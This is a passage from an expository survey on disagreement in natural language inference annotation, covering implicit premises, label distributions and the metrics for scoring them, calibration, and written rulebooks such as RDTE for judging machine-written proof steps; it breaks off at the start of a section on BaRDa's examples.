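Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, used a stricter procedure to annotate 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Annotators first had to identify an *argumentation scheme*, a familiar pattern of reasoning such as an appeal to authority or a charge of hypocrisy. They then wrote the scheme as an "if … then" sentence and added missing premises until the conclusion followed logically. One tweet tells an official he should go to jail for making a useless vaccine compulsory. Its scheme is that if someone does something morally wrong, then they deserve condemnation, and its unstated premise is that making the vaccine compulsory was wrong.

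At least three people annotated each tweet, and their alpha was 0.516 on whether it contained an enthymeme. That is middling agreement for a yes-or-no question after a four-month campaign with detailed guidelines. It is hard to compare with earlier collections, because several report agreement only for other decisions, such as which side an argument takes, or don't report it at all. In an earlier study of online debates that Pastor and Oostdijk cite, annotators wrote the premises in their own words, and only 32% of those words overlapped.

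Software can now write the premises too. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, had a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, supply one, two or three sentences connecting a premise to a claim. Other programs translated everything into logical formulas, and a solver tested whether the claim followed. The table gives the share of 250 claims from each of two datasets that the solver could derive:

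| Premises added | Arguments from news comments | Stories with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 50% |
| The dataset's own premise | 29% | 52% |
| One sentence from the model | 48% | 62% |
| Two sentences | 50% | 66% |
| Three sentences | 56% | 72% |

The top row is a reason for caution. In one of the stories, Jane teaches piano, and the claim is that she spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. Nobody would say this follows, yet the solver derived half of such claims with no added premise. The software counts two phrases as the same if they are similar enough, so each added sentence gives it more chances to find a match. Nobody judged whether the premises the model added were true. The experiment shows that a model can write sentences that bring a premise closer to a claim, but it could do the same for a bad argument.

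### Why a proof can't contain everything

If unstated premises cause disagreement, an obvious remedy is to write them all down. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", that shows why this can't be done completely. Slightly simplified, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
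- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But it won't yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles has to write down that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise accepts this new premise, C, and asks why it should now accept Z. Achilles adds another premise, D, and so on:

C = (A ∧ B) → Z
D = (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z
E = (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z

The list of premises never reaches the conclusion, Z. The usual moral is that a reasoner has to apply a rule of inference, and that adding the rule as a premise doesn't do this. A checker who accepts "No heavy vehicle may cross" and "The van is a heavy vehicle", but not "The van may not cross", isn't missing a premise.

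Carroll's regress doesn't justify leaving facts out of an inference, though it is sometimes used that way. Carroll's premise C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true", adds no information because Z already follows from A and B, whereas "The bakery has no exemption" does, because bakeries sometimes have exemptions. The regress concerns only the logic of a step, so a prover could in principle write down every fact and then stop.

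In practice, the prover cannot list every possible exception. A police officer may wave the van through, the council may have lacked the power to close the bridge, or a court may have suspended the order that morning. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the *qualification problem*. The prover could write "Nothing exempts the van from the closure", which covers every exception, but no checker could verify this case by case, and it is almost as strong a claim as the conclusion.

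### What a checker may supply

Since some premises must stay unstated, checkers need a rule about which ones they may fill in. One candidate is that *a checker may supply only what the intended audience accepts*. This matches how people write, since Pastor and Oostdijk explain, following Grice, that speakers leave out what their audience already takes for granted because saying it would waste time. The guidelines of the first textual entailment challenge similarly let annotators presuppose common knowledge, for example that a company has a CEO or that a country's president is one of its citizens.

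One objection is that audiences accept things that are false or disputed. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not challenge claims that the slogans only implied, such as that the left would introduce property taxes, but resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright. Pastor and Oostdijk also cite the linguist Anne Reboul's explanation that readers who work out an unstated message themselves come to regard it as their own idea. On this view, the premises that a checker fills in most easily deserve the most suspicion.

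Another objection is that checkers have to guess which background knowledge they may use. One textual entailment problem has the premise that an atomic bomb "was exploded on Hiroshima" on 6 August 1945, and the hypothesis that an atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima in 1945. The hypothesis is common knowledge, so if checkers may use common knowledge, it follows without the premise. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's experts set that knowledge aside and said that the inference needs the additional premise that exploding a bomb implies dropping it, which is false in general. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis think people in this position try to work out what they are expected to do in the test, ignoring some of their knowledge but not all of it. In the pilot by Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues, people apparently did this even though they were instructed to use only the information in the sentences.

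Both objections call for a tighter rule. The instructions can name the audience, such as people who drive commercial vehicles for a living. They can forbid a checker from adding the conclusion, or anything that implies it without the stated premises. They can also let her add only premises the audience would accept, without requiring her to add them, so that she can still reject a premise that most people believe but she knows is false. This doesn't help when she shares the audience's false belief.

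The other candidate rule is that checkers must write down any background knowledge they use. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis recommend this because it removes the guesswork. People can use any knowledge they like if they list it, and others can see what the verdict depends on.

The standard objection is that the rule is too easy to satisfy, since any argument becomes valid if one adds "If these premises are true, so is the conclusion", which is Achilles's C. The objection goes back at least to the 1980s, and Pastor and Oostdijk mention it. For step 2, a checker could add "If the bridge is closed to heavy vehicles and the van is one, the van cannot cross". Pastor and Oostdijk reply that the added premise must belong to a recognised scheme. One could also require it to apply to other cases. "Vehicles that a closure covers may not cross unless they have an exemption" applies to every bridge, so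 a checker can test it against other bridges. Its exception also shows that the proof must establish that the van has no exemption.

Argumentation theorists warn that anyone who fills in another person's unstated premises risks misrepresenting the argument as weaker than it is. This risk is easier to manage with a prover than with someone who can't be consulted, because the checker can ask the prover whether the premise is the intended one.

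Checkers who list unstated premises can all miss some, and writing down the rest takes time. Pooling several checkers' lists reduces the number missed. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis needed several minutes of expert time per problem and nearly six months to collect the answers for 150 problems. Asking for written premises only on steps where checkers disagree would take less time, but it would miss any premise that they all assume without noticing.

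The two rules work better together. A checker of step 2 could supply and write down the premise that "closed" means "not allowed", because any reader accepts it. She couldn't supply the premise about the exemption, because readers have no way of knowing whether the bakery has one. She would reject the step and name the gap, and the prover would have to add "The bakery has no exemption" as a leaf, preferably with a source. A more lenient version would let her presume there is no exemption because most bakeries have none. Whether a likely presumption is good enough depends partly on how much support a conclusion needs, which informal logic treats separately as *sufficiency*.

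### Replacing a caption with its photograph

If disagreement comes from missing information, it should shrink when people get more. SNLI can be used to test this because its premises are photo captions and the photographs still exist. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption, and later the same five judged it against the photograph. Each time they chose a label, gave a one-sentence reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The 21 annotators were mostly students and researchers, and three had co-written the paper.

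Average entropy was 0.47 bits with the caption and 0.54 with the photograph, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers left out their own judgments, it vanished. The average conceals a lot of movement:

| Change from caption to photograph | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Equally divided, but over different labels or in different proportions | 22 |
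| Unanimous both times, with a different label | 27 |
| No change in the votes | 28 |

The comparison is less damaging to the information theory than it looks from the first two rows. The five had been unanimous about 105 of the captions, so disagreement on those could only rise or stay at zero. On the 120 captions that had divided them, disagreement fell in 63 cases and, calculating from the published counts, rose in at most 35. So the photograph often helped when the five had disagreed. Part of that fall is probably luck, however, because a group of five that happens to split once will often split less the next time.

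Two examples suggest why the photograph sometimes didn't help. One hypothesis is that a dog playing with a football is happy. Three people chose neutral and two chose entailment, and all five kept their labels after seeing the photograph. They disagreed about whether playing is enough to show that a dog is happy, and the photograph was irrelevant to that. In another pair, the photograph introduced a disagreement. The caption was "A man, a gun, and a dog" and the hypothesis was that a hunter is posing with his dog. With only the caption, all five chose neutral. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting and not posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting.

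People did not feel that they lacked information, either. On pairs that split three to two, average confidence was 4.7 with the caption and 4.8 with the photograph, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs. Asking checkers how sure they are would therefore only weakly indicate which steps are disputed. Comparing labels alone would also miss some changes in reasoning. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations from the 170 items on which disagreement had changed, and in 157 of those pairs the annotator had kept the label but given a different reason.

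This tests different information rather than added information, because the photograph replaced the caption. A photograph also shows many things that nobody chose to answer the question in dispute. The Wikipedia paragraphs that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed their raters had the same problem. A photograph of the old bridge might show the sign, a lorry halfway across and a man in a reflective jacket, and checkers could argue about all of them. A sentence saying that the bakery has no exemption would supply one missing fact and raise few new questions.

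Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis came close to testing this remedy. They ended up with 64 problems that had their missing premises written in, but they didn't report giving these versions to a new panel to see whether its members agreed.

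## Graded labels and label distributions in place of one verdict

People will still disagree about some pairs after someone has rewritten the ambiguous sentences and added the missing premises. The gold label hides this disagreement, so researchers have proposed two replacements, the graded label and the label distribution. A *graded label* is one person's rating, on a scale, of how strongly the premise supports the hypothesis.

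### Grading one person's judgment

For *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016), annotators read a short context and rated a hypothesis as very likely (5), likely (4), plausible (3), technically possible (2) or impossible (1). The contexts came mostly from SNLI and a collection of short stories. Programs generated the hypotheses so that the dataset wouldn't be limited to what people think of when asked to write a true or false sentence. The scale suits the raffle example, where "John lost" can be rated very likely. But it has no rating for "certain", so "Tom is tall" would also get a 5 when the premise is that Tom is tall and thin.

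*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) replaced the categories with probabilities. For a set of SNLI pairs, people estimated how likely the hypothesis was, on a scale with 10,000 positions. A position x corresponds to the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000))),

where β is a constant. Moving one position changes p by about β × p(1 − p), so the steps are about 25 times finer at 99% than at 50%. This gives raters room to separate the nearly certain from the very likely.

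Nighojkar and colleagues criticise this dataset because several of its probabilities fit poorly with the votes SNLI's annotators cast on the same pairs, and because other researchers found that training a model on it seemed to make the model worse at related tasks. The poor fit isn't necessarily a fault, because five people can all choose neutral for a hypothesis whether they consider it 10% or 80% likely.

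### Two ways to get 70%

Suppose that it is March, and the hypothesis is "The wedding will be next year". Ten people judge it twice, with a different premise each time:

- Premise A: The wedding will be next December.
- Premise B: The wedding will be next year unless the hall has a cancellation this year, and the hall puts the chance of one at 30%.

With premise A, seven people take "next December" to mean December of next year, and three take it to mean the coming December. All ten are certain. With premise B, everybody thinks the hypothesis is 70% likely.

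| | Premise A | Premise B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 100 | seven at 100, three at 0 | ten at 70 |
| Average rating | 70 | 70 |
| Labels, if entailment requires near certainty | seven entailment, three contradiction | ten neutral |
| Entropy of the labels | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| What would settle the matter | asking which December the writer meant | waiting to hear from the hall |

A caterer deciding whether to keep this December free should act differently in the two cases. With premise A, she can phone the couple and ask, but with premise B, the couple don't know either, so she might ask for a deposit. Collecting more judgments wouldn't help her in either case.

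The average rating is 70 for both premises, so it doesn't show that people read premise A in two ways. The label distribution shows the split, but for premise B it would be the same if everyone had thought the hypothesis 20% likely. Keeping each person's rating preserves both the split and how likely people thought the hypothesis was.

Real judgments are seldom as tidy as those in the column for premise B. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected likelihood ratings from 0 to 100 for 210 everyday inferences, with 25 to 30 people rating each item. In one item, the premise is that a drought occurred in the region, and the hypothesis is that the crops perished. Raters mostly agreed when a hypothesis was very likely or very unlikely, but they did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item.

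These ratings didn't split into two camps either, and usually formed a single wide hump. A statistical test found no significant sign of a second peak on any item, though with about 28 ratings per item it could easily miss a small one. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their averages had a 0.98 correlation with the original ones. So a group's average of 70 may be reliable even if some people in it say 50 and others say 90.

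### Scoring a predicted distribution

Researchers who want a program to predict a label distribution need to measure how far its prediction is from the human one. Let p be the shares of annotators who chose each label and q the program's prediction. In this example, the program is too sure of the majority label:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators (p) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
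| Prediction (q) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Midpoint of the two (m) | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

*Cross-entropy* is the usual quantity that developers minimise when they train a classifier:

CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = 0.09 + 1.30 + 0.43 = 1.82 bits.

If the gold label were the target, only entailment would count, and the score would be −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, which is close to perfect. Training on *soft labels*, which uses the annotators' shares as the target, heavily penalises the same prediction for giving neutral too little probability.

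Cross-entropy isn't zero even when the prediction is exactly right, because it includes the entropy of the annotators' own votes, 1.30 bits here. Averages over many pairs are therefore hard to interpret. A perfect prediction for a 50/50 pair scores 1 bit, which is worse than the 0.32 bits for predicting 80% on a unanimous one. Subtracting the entropy gives the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

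KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 1.82 − 1.30 = 0.52 bits,

which is 0 for an exact match. It becomes infinite if the prediction gives no probability to a label that even one annotator chose.

The *Jensen–Shannon distance* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)) = √(½ × 0.082 + ½ × 0.117) ≈ 0.32.

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. *Total variation distance* is simpler still:

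TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30.

It is the share of votes that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, here 30 out of 100.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Another program might predict 0.65, 0.35 and 0. It scores better than the first program on total variation distance (0.10) and Jensen–Shannon distance (0.23), but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to contradiction, which 10% of the annotators chose. This is a serious failure only if missing a small minority matters.

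None of these measures accounts for the order of the labels. If everyone rates a hypothesis 4 out of 5, predicting that everyone will choose 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting that everyone will choose 1, yet the total variation distance is 1 in both cases. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the share of votes that must move by how far they move, so it is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

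### Calibration when there is no single answer

A program is *calibrated* if it is right as often as its confidence suggests, for example on 70% of the pairs for which it is 70% confident. The standard measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the program's answers into groups by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (group size / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

"Right" here means matching the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gives perverse results on pairs that divide annotators. A program that always predicts the human distribution exactly would choose entailment with 60% confidence on the 60/30/10 pair. Because it matches the majority on every pair, its accuracy is 100%, so its 60% confidence counts as an error of 0.4.

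Baan and colleagues tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared the perfect program with RoBERTa, which they had trained on SNLI, before and after *temperature scaling*. This common correction divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which can make its probabilities less extreme.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Perfect prediction of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
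| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The program that has people's exact votes scores worst of the three on the standard measure. The rescaling that seemed to fix RoBERTa hardly brought its predictions closer to the votes. It reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly exact ones.

The standard measure suits a program whose confidence is meant to be the probability that most people would choose a given label. For the 60/30/10 pair, that probability is close to 100% when a hundred people vote. The confusion comes from reading the same number as the share of people who choose the label. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted and human distributions for each pair, which also identifies the bad predictions. To set a realistic target, they sampled 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treated them as a prediction. These small human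 samples came far closer to the full vote than either version of RoBERTa did.

### How closely programs match people

In 2020 Nie and colleagues compared nine language models, trained on the gold labels of SNLI and MultiNLI, with the votes in ChaosNLI. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. On the MultiNLI pairs, no model's probabilities were closer to the votes than an even three-way split. More accurate models weren't reliably closer to the votes, and the least accurate model had the best KL divergence. This makes sense because models trained on single verdicts learn to be confident.

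Later work trained models on the votes themselves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, had a language model with seven billion parameters write out a probability for each label, and rewarded it according to

reward = (H(p) / log₂ 3) × (1 − JSD(p, q)),

where H(p) is the entropy of the votes. The prediction in the 60/30/10 example would earn 0.82 × 0.68, or about 0.56. The table gives average Jensen–Shannon distances from the ChaosNLI votes. The studies used different models and sometimes different test pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.

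| Prediction | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Even three-way split | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Best model of 2020 (Nie and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| A 2022 method listed by Wu and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues, rewarded for the majority label | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Wu and colleagues, rewarded for matching the votes | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| A second panel of 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

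Training on the votes clearly helped and also raised accuracy on the majority label from 70% to 77% over both sets of pairs. But the best predictions are still more than twice as far from the votes as a new panel's votes are.

Wu and colleagues included the entropy factor in the reward to make divisive pairs count for more, but under their formulas it should have very little effect. The training procedure has the model answer the same pair several times, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in the group by the same factor, such as 0.82, therefore changes almost nothing. The exception is a unanimous pair, where the factor is zero and the model gets no feedback. Removing the factor changed the overall distance only from 0.181 to 0.192, which could be chance variation between training runs.

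Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that training on votes does more than make a model less confident in general. Kohli compared it with *label smoothing*, which softens every gold label by the same amount and needs no extra annotators. With a smoothing strength of 0.3, for example, the majority label gets 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the votes on average, but it didn't help the model predict which pairs divide people. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy was 0.49 with plain gold labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with the real votes. The advantage remained when Kohli trained on 80 annotators' votes and tested on those of the other 20.

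Collecting a hundred votes per pair is expensive, so some researchers have tried to infer the distribution from a few people's reasons. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a few annotators' labels and explanations, which brought the models' distributions closer to ChaosNLI's. But distributions at a similar distance from the human one could have quite different shapes, and models trained on them behaved differently. A follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), had a language model write the explanations and used a few human labels to choose among them. The chosen explanations worked about as well as human ones, so a model can evidently produce the kinds of reasons people give, though the method still needed human labels to select them.

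The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, included the 500 pairs of VariErr. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, the measure used in earlier rounds, because it behaved counterintuitively. For VariErr they used a version of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. The best team scored 0.23, compared with 0.60 for always predicting the most common distribution and 0.68 for guessing at random. Another team had a language model write 128 explanations per pair and measured how much they conflicted. It scored 0.31, a statistical tie for first place.

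Most leading teams predicted each annotator's label separately and then added up the predictions. In the competition's other task, predicting which labels a particular annotator would choose, the best error rate on VariErr was 12%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. Several systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label, so these results may not carry over to pairs without explanations.

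Models do worse when they have to produce graded labels without special training. Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate each of the 210 inferences 30 times. The models roughly matched people on very likely and very unlikely hypotheses, but they rarely gave ratings near the middle, and their answers almost never varied as much as people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than the human ratings on every item. However, there is no strong reason to expect 30 answers from one model to vary as much as answers from 30 people.

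### The case against label distributions

A label distribution estimated from a few votes is noisy. If 70% of all annotators would choose entailment for a pair and 30% neutral, five random votes will be unanimous about 17% of the time, and their distribution will be off by 0.17 on average in total variation distance. The average error is about 0.08 with 20 votes and about 0.04 with 100. This noise also affects how researchers judge models. When Riedler and colleagues compared 13 models with the votes of five people on SNLI captions, the best model was 0.19 away on average, and part of that gap must come from noise in the votes.

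For training, few votes go further than one might expect, because the noise partly averages out over many pairs. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and measured how much of the gain from using all 100 each subset produced:

| Annotators per pair | Gain in KL divergence | Gain in identifying divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
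| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three people are often enough to find the majority label, which dominates the KL divergence, but more are needed to distinguish a 70/30 pair from a 90/10 one. Adding a third of a vote to every label before computing the shares also helps. Five votes for entailment then become about 89% for entailment and 6% for each of the other two labels, instead of 100% and 0%. This doesn't help someone who has five verdicts on one proof step and no other data. Kohli also kept the set of pairs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to collect ten votes each on 2,000 pairs or one vote each on 20,000 pairs.

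A more basic complaint is that label distributions preserve mistakes along with legitimate disagreement. If 60% of annotators wrongly conclude that Ana probably has the rare disease, a model trained on their votes will learn to give that conclusion a probability of 60%. A gold label would be worse in this case, since it would give the mistake 100%. But when only a tenth of annotators have slipped, the gold label removes the error and the distribution keeps it. A second round like VariErr's can remove many slips before anyone computes the distribution. It won't catch a fallacy that many people share, though, so distributions are better suited to questions about what words convey than to questions of logic or arithmetic.

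The distribution also depends on who votes. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that the votes of ChaosNLI's online workers may not be the most representative. Tests with new annotators don't fully resolve this concern, because the people who reproduced Kamath and colleagues' ratings came from the same kind of pool as the original raters, and so did Kohli's 20 held-out annotators. The 2025 competition didn't test other groups either, since every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

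Gold labels have the same weakness, as the example of the chemists showed. A distribution at least lets us see the difference between two groups. If 90% of lorry drivers and 40% of office workers accept that a four-tonne van is a heavy vehicle, pooling equal numbers of them gives 65%, which describes neither group. Reporting the groups separately avoids this, if there is a record of who the annotators were. Predicting individual annotators' labels would go further, because one could then estimate the verdict of any panel of similar people. In the competition, one team found that annotators' past labels helped a great deal and their demographic details hardly at all, while another got better results by including nationality and ethnicity.

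## Written rules for judging proof steps, and how far they produce agreement

A label distribution shows how much people disagree, but someone who has to accept or reject a proof step needs a single verdict. Giving checkers detailed written rules is one way to get matching verdicts. The best evidence on whether this works comes from three collections of judgments on machine-written proof steps, two made with brief instructions and one with a long rulebook.

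### Brief instructions

The question-answering system in *Entailer* had to learn to recognize bad proof steps, but EntailmentBank contains only good ones. *Entailer* therefore used an early version of the system to generate proofs of wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions. One step was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Three online workers judged each of 3,673 such steps.

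The workers knew that every conclusion was meant to be false, and their job was to find the fault. They first marked each premise as true or false. Then they assumed all the premises were true and answered whether the conclusion would follow, with "yes", "no", "it depends" or "unsure". Weir and colleagues later described this as simply asking whether the "reasoning goes wrong", which is a little unfair, but the instructions didn't specify how strong the support had to be or what to do about a premise that contributes nothing. Workers could report a missing fact only after accepting the premises and the reasoning, so a gap didn't count against a step. When three votes gave no majority, three more people voted. The developers dropped about 8% of the steps and ended up with 3,391 verdicts.

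Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, used the same approach for steps written by GPT-3, an older language model. They called a step valid if a person who took the premises as true "would reasonably conclude" the hypothesis. They concede that sensible people will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, and give this example: if plutonium is not fissile and plutonium is radioactive, then plutonium is dangerous. The first premise doesn't help, and whether the second is enough depends on how much radioactivity a person thinks is dangerous. For the published dataset, Clark and colleagues kept the steps on which the workers agreed most.

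### The RDTE rulebook

Weir and colleagues built their dataset, RDTE (short for Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), on the idea that a valid step is a good argument for its conclusion. They borrowed three criteria from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, where Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair had proposed them in 1977. They added a fourth, redundancy, because a program that tries to prove every premise wastes effort if two premises make the same point. Annotators score each criterion from 1 to 5:

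| Criterion | What the annotator judges |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion. "Birds have wings" matters more to "Birds can fly" than "The earth has oxygen" does. |
| Acceptability | Whether a premise is true |
| Redundancy | Whether a premise adds anything to the others (5 means that it is entirely new) |
| Sufficiency | Whether the premises together supply all the grounds needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe |

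The sufficiency score is the verdict on the step, and 4 or 5 counts as "follows". Annotators don't choose it freely. They go through more than thirty checks, many of which set or limit the score. Some of the checks for science questions are:

| If this is true of the step | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise just restates the conclusion | at most 2 |
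| There is any logical error | at most 2 |
| At least two of these apply: a redundant premise, an untrue one, an irrelevant one, missing information | at most 2 |
| The premises leave out something that a 10-year-old would not work out | at most 3 |
| One premise is untrue, but the step would otherwise be perfect | 3 |
| The premises leave out only something that a 10-year-old would work out | at most 4 |
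| Two premises are enough, and a third is redundant | 4 |

One of the paper's examples concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises, all true, are that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. The first two get full marks, and the third gets 3 for relevance because the argument is hardly weaker without it. But the premises don't connect erosion with this particular widening, which another process could have caused. The step gets a 2 because it has both missing information and a superfluous premise. The written explanation calls the third premise redundant, although it lost marks for relevance and not for redundancy, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

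These rules would settle one of the disputes about the bakery's van. Step 1 infers "The van is a heavy vehicle" from the van's weight without giving a limit for "heavy". A 10-year-old couldn't work the limit out, so the step gets at most 3 and fails. If the prover adds the premise that vehicles over three and a half tonnes are heavy, the step passes, and any remaining doubt is about whether that premise is acceptable.

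The rules do less to produce agreement on step 2, which assumes that the bakery has no exemption from the bridge's closure. One checker may think any 10-year-old would assume this, and give the step a 4. Another may think no 10-year-old would know about exemptions, and give it a 3. The cut-off falls between these two scores, so one accepts the step and the other rejects it.

### What the rulebook changed

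Four of the paper's authors annotated about 1,000 steps, with two people judging each one. Their agreement was clearly higher than in the older data:

| Steps | Instructions | Annotators | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDTE | More than thirty checks | Four of the researchers | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Entailer | Brief | Online workers | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 (before Clark and colleagues' selection) | Brief | Online workers | 0.61 | 0.31 |

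Only 27% of the RDTE steps were rated sufficient, even though newer models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, had written them. In 49% of the steps at least one premise was irrelevant, and in 36% at least one was redundant. By contrast, workers with the brief instructions accepted most of the steps they saw, including many that Weir and colleagues consider fallacious.

The comparison doesn't show that the rules caused the higher agreement. The three groups judged different steps, and researchers who have spent months on a project will agree more than strangers online, whatever the instructions. The four had also annotated several examples together and written the checks from that experience. One of them judged every step, so the figures show how well the other three matched that one person. A fair test would give the same steps to the same kind of people, with and without the rulebook. Kalouli, Real and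 colleagues came closer to this with their nine students. More detailed instructions hardly improved the students' agreement on controversial pairs, but those instructions were still far less detailed than RDTE's.

The number of possible answers may also affect agreement. If annotators can answer only yes or no, two random verdicts differ at most half the time, so a raw agreement of 0.61 allows an alpha of at most 1 − 0.39/0.5 = 0.22. The reported alpha of 0.31 suggests that the GPT-3 figures include other answers, such as "unsure". The RDTE figures are consistent with a two-way split between sufficient and insufficient, which leaves fewer ways to disagree. Alpha corrects for much of this difference, so it is better than raw agreement for comparing the two.

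### Slips or different standards

When two annotators' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, the researchers discussed the step and settled on one verdict. They attribute the vast majority of these disagreements to human error, such as missing one of the checks or overlooking a flaw. This seems to conflict with Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that many disagreements about entailment persist no matter how many people one asks.

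The two findings are compatible, because what counts as an error depends on the rules. An annotator who accepts a step with a superfluous premise and a small gap is applying a lenient standard under the brief instructions, but has missed a check under RDTE. People usually admit such mistakes when someone shows them the rule, so discussion can produce agreement. They may also agree because one person gives way, especially to a colleague who has annotated every item. Weir and colleagues don't report how many disagreements they attributed to error or how they decided.

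If slips do explain everything, the rules are hard to apply. Suppose each annotator slips independently at the same rate e. Two annotators then disagree when exactly one of them slips, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.21,

which gives e ≈ 0.12. The people who wrote the rulebook would be getting about one step in eight wrong on their own. That isn't surprising with more than thirty checks per step, and a shorter list might produce fewer slips but leave more to judgment.

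The rules also seem to have left room for judgment even among the people who wrote them. In the worked examples that Weir and colleagues wrote for GPT-4, one question has the wrong answer "Natural selection cannot occur without competition for unlimited resources". Two of the steps proposed for it got full marks for every premise and the same written criticism, that the premises don't specify the role of unlimited resources, but one scored 3 for sufficiency and the other 2. A third step got almost the same criticism, plus a comment that one premise is somewhat redundant, yet it scored 4, which counts as sufficient.

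### Whether someone else can use the rules

A rulebook is much more useful if it works for people who didn't help to write it. No such group has tried RDTE, but Weir and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4. On the science steps, when scores of 4 and 5 both counted as acceptance, the researchers judged only 39% of the steps GPT-4 accepted to be sufficient. With Clark and colleagues' brief question the figure was 40%, so the rulebook hadn't made GPT-4's acceptances any more reliable. Counting only scores of 5 raised the rulebook's figure to 59%, but GPT-4 then missed 43% of the sufficient steps. Adding worked examples helped more. GPT-4 had the same scale and wording as the researchers but applied them more leniently. A newer model may follow the rules better, but a new human checker could easily be too lenient as well.

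The same experiment shows how much a verdict depends on the rulebook. GPT-4 also judged the BaRDa steps under both sets of instructions. Of the steps that BaRDa labels valid, it accepted:

- 85% with the brief question
- 70% with the RDTE rules, counting scores of 4 and 5
- 31% with the RDTE rules, counting only 5

The steps and the program were the same. Part of the drop comes from steps with false premises, which can count as valid in BaRDa but score lower under RDTE.

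An agreed rule may therefore be arbitrary, like the rule to drive on the right. Nothing about entailment makes a 10-year-old the correct judge of which facts a step may leave out, and a rule that mentioned a 14-year-old would produce as much agreement but different verdicts. Weir and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They follow Blair, who calls sufficiency a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation, and they wrote somewhat different checks for each of their two kinds of question.

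Arbitrary rules can still be useful, because anyone who knows them knows what a verdict of "sufficient" means and can argue for a stricter rule if the stakes are higher. With brief instructions, a yes from one worker may not mean the same thing as a yes from another. But the higher alpha is not evidence that the verdicts are correct. If the rule about 10-year-olds allows a gap that matters, every checker who applies it properly will accept that gap.

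### "This step follows" and "this sentence is true"

Some disagreements arise because checkers are answering different questions. One may be judging whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, and another whether the sentences are true. Clark and colleagues built BaRDa to keep the two apart. Their examples about a suit of armor show the possible combinations:

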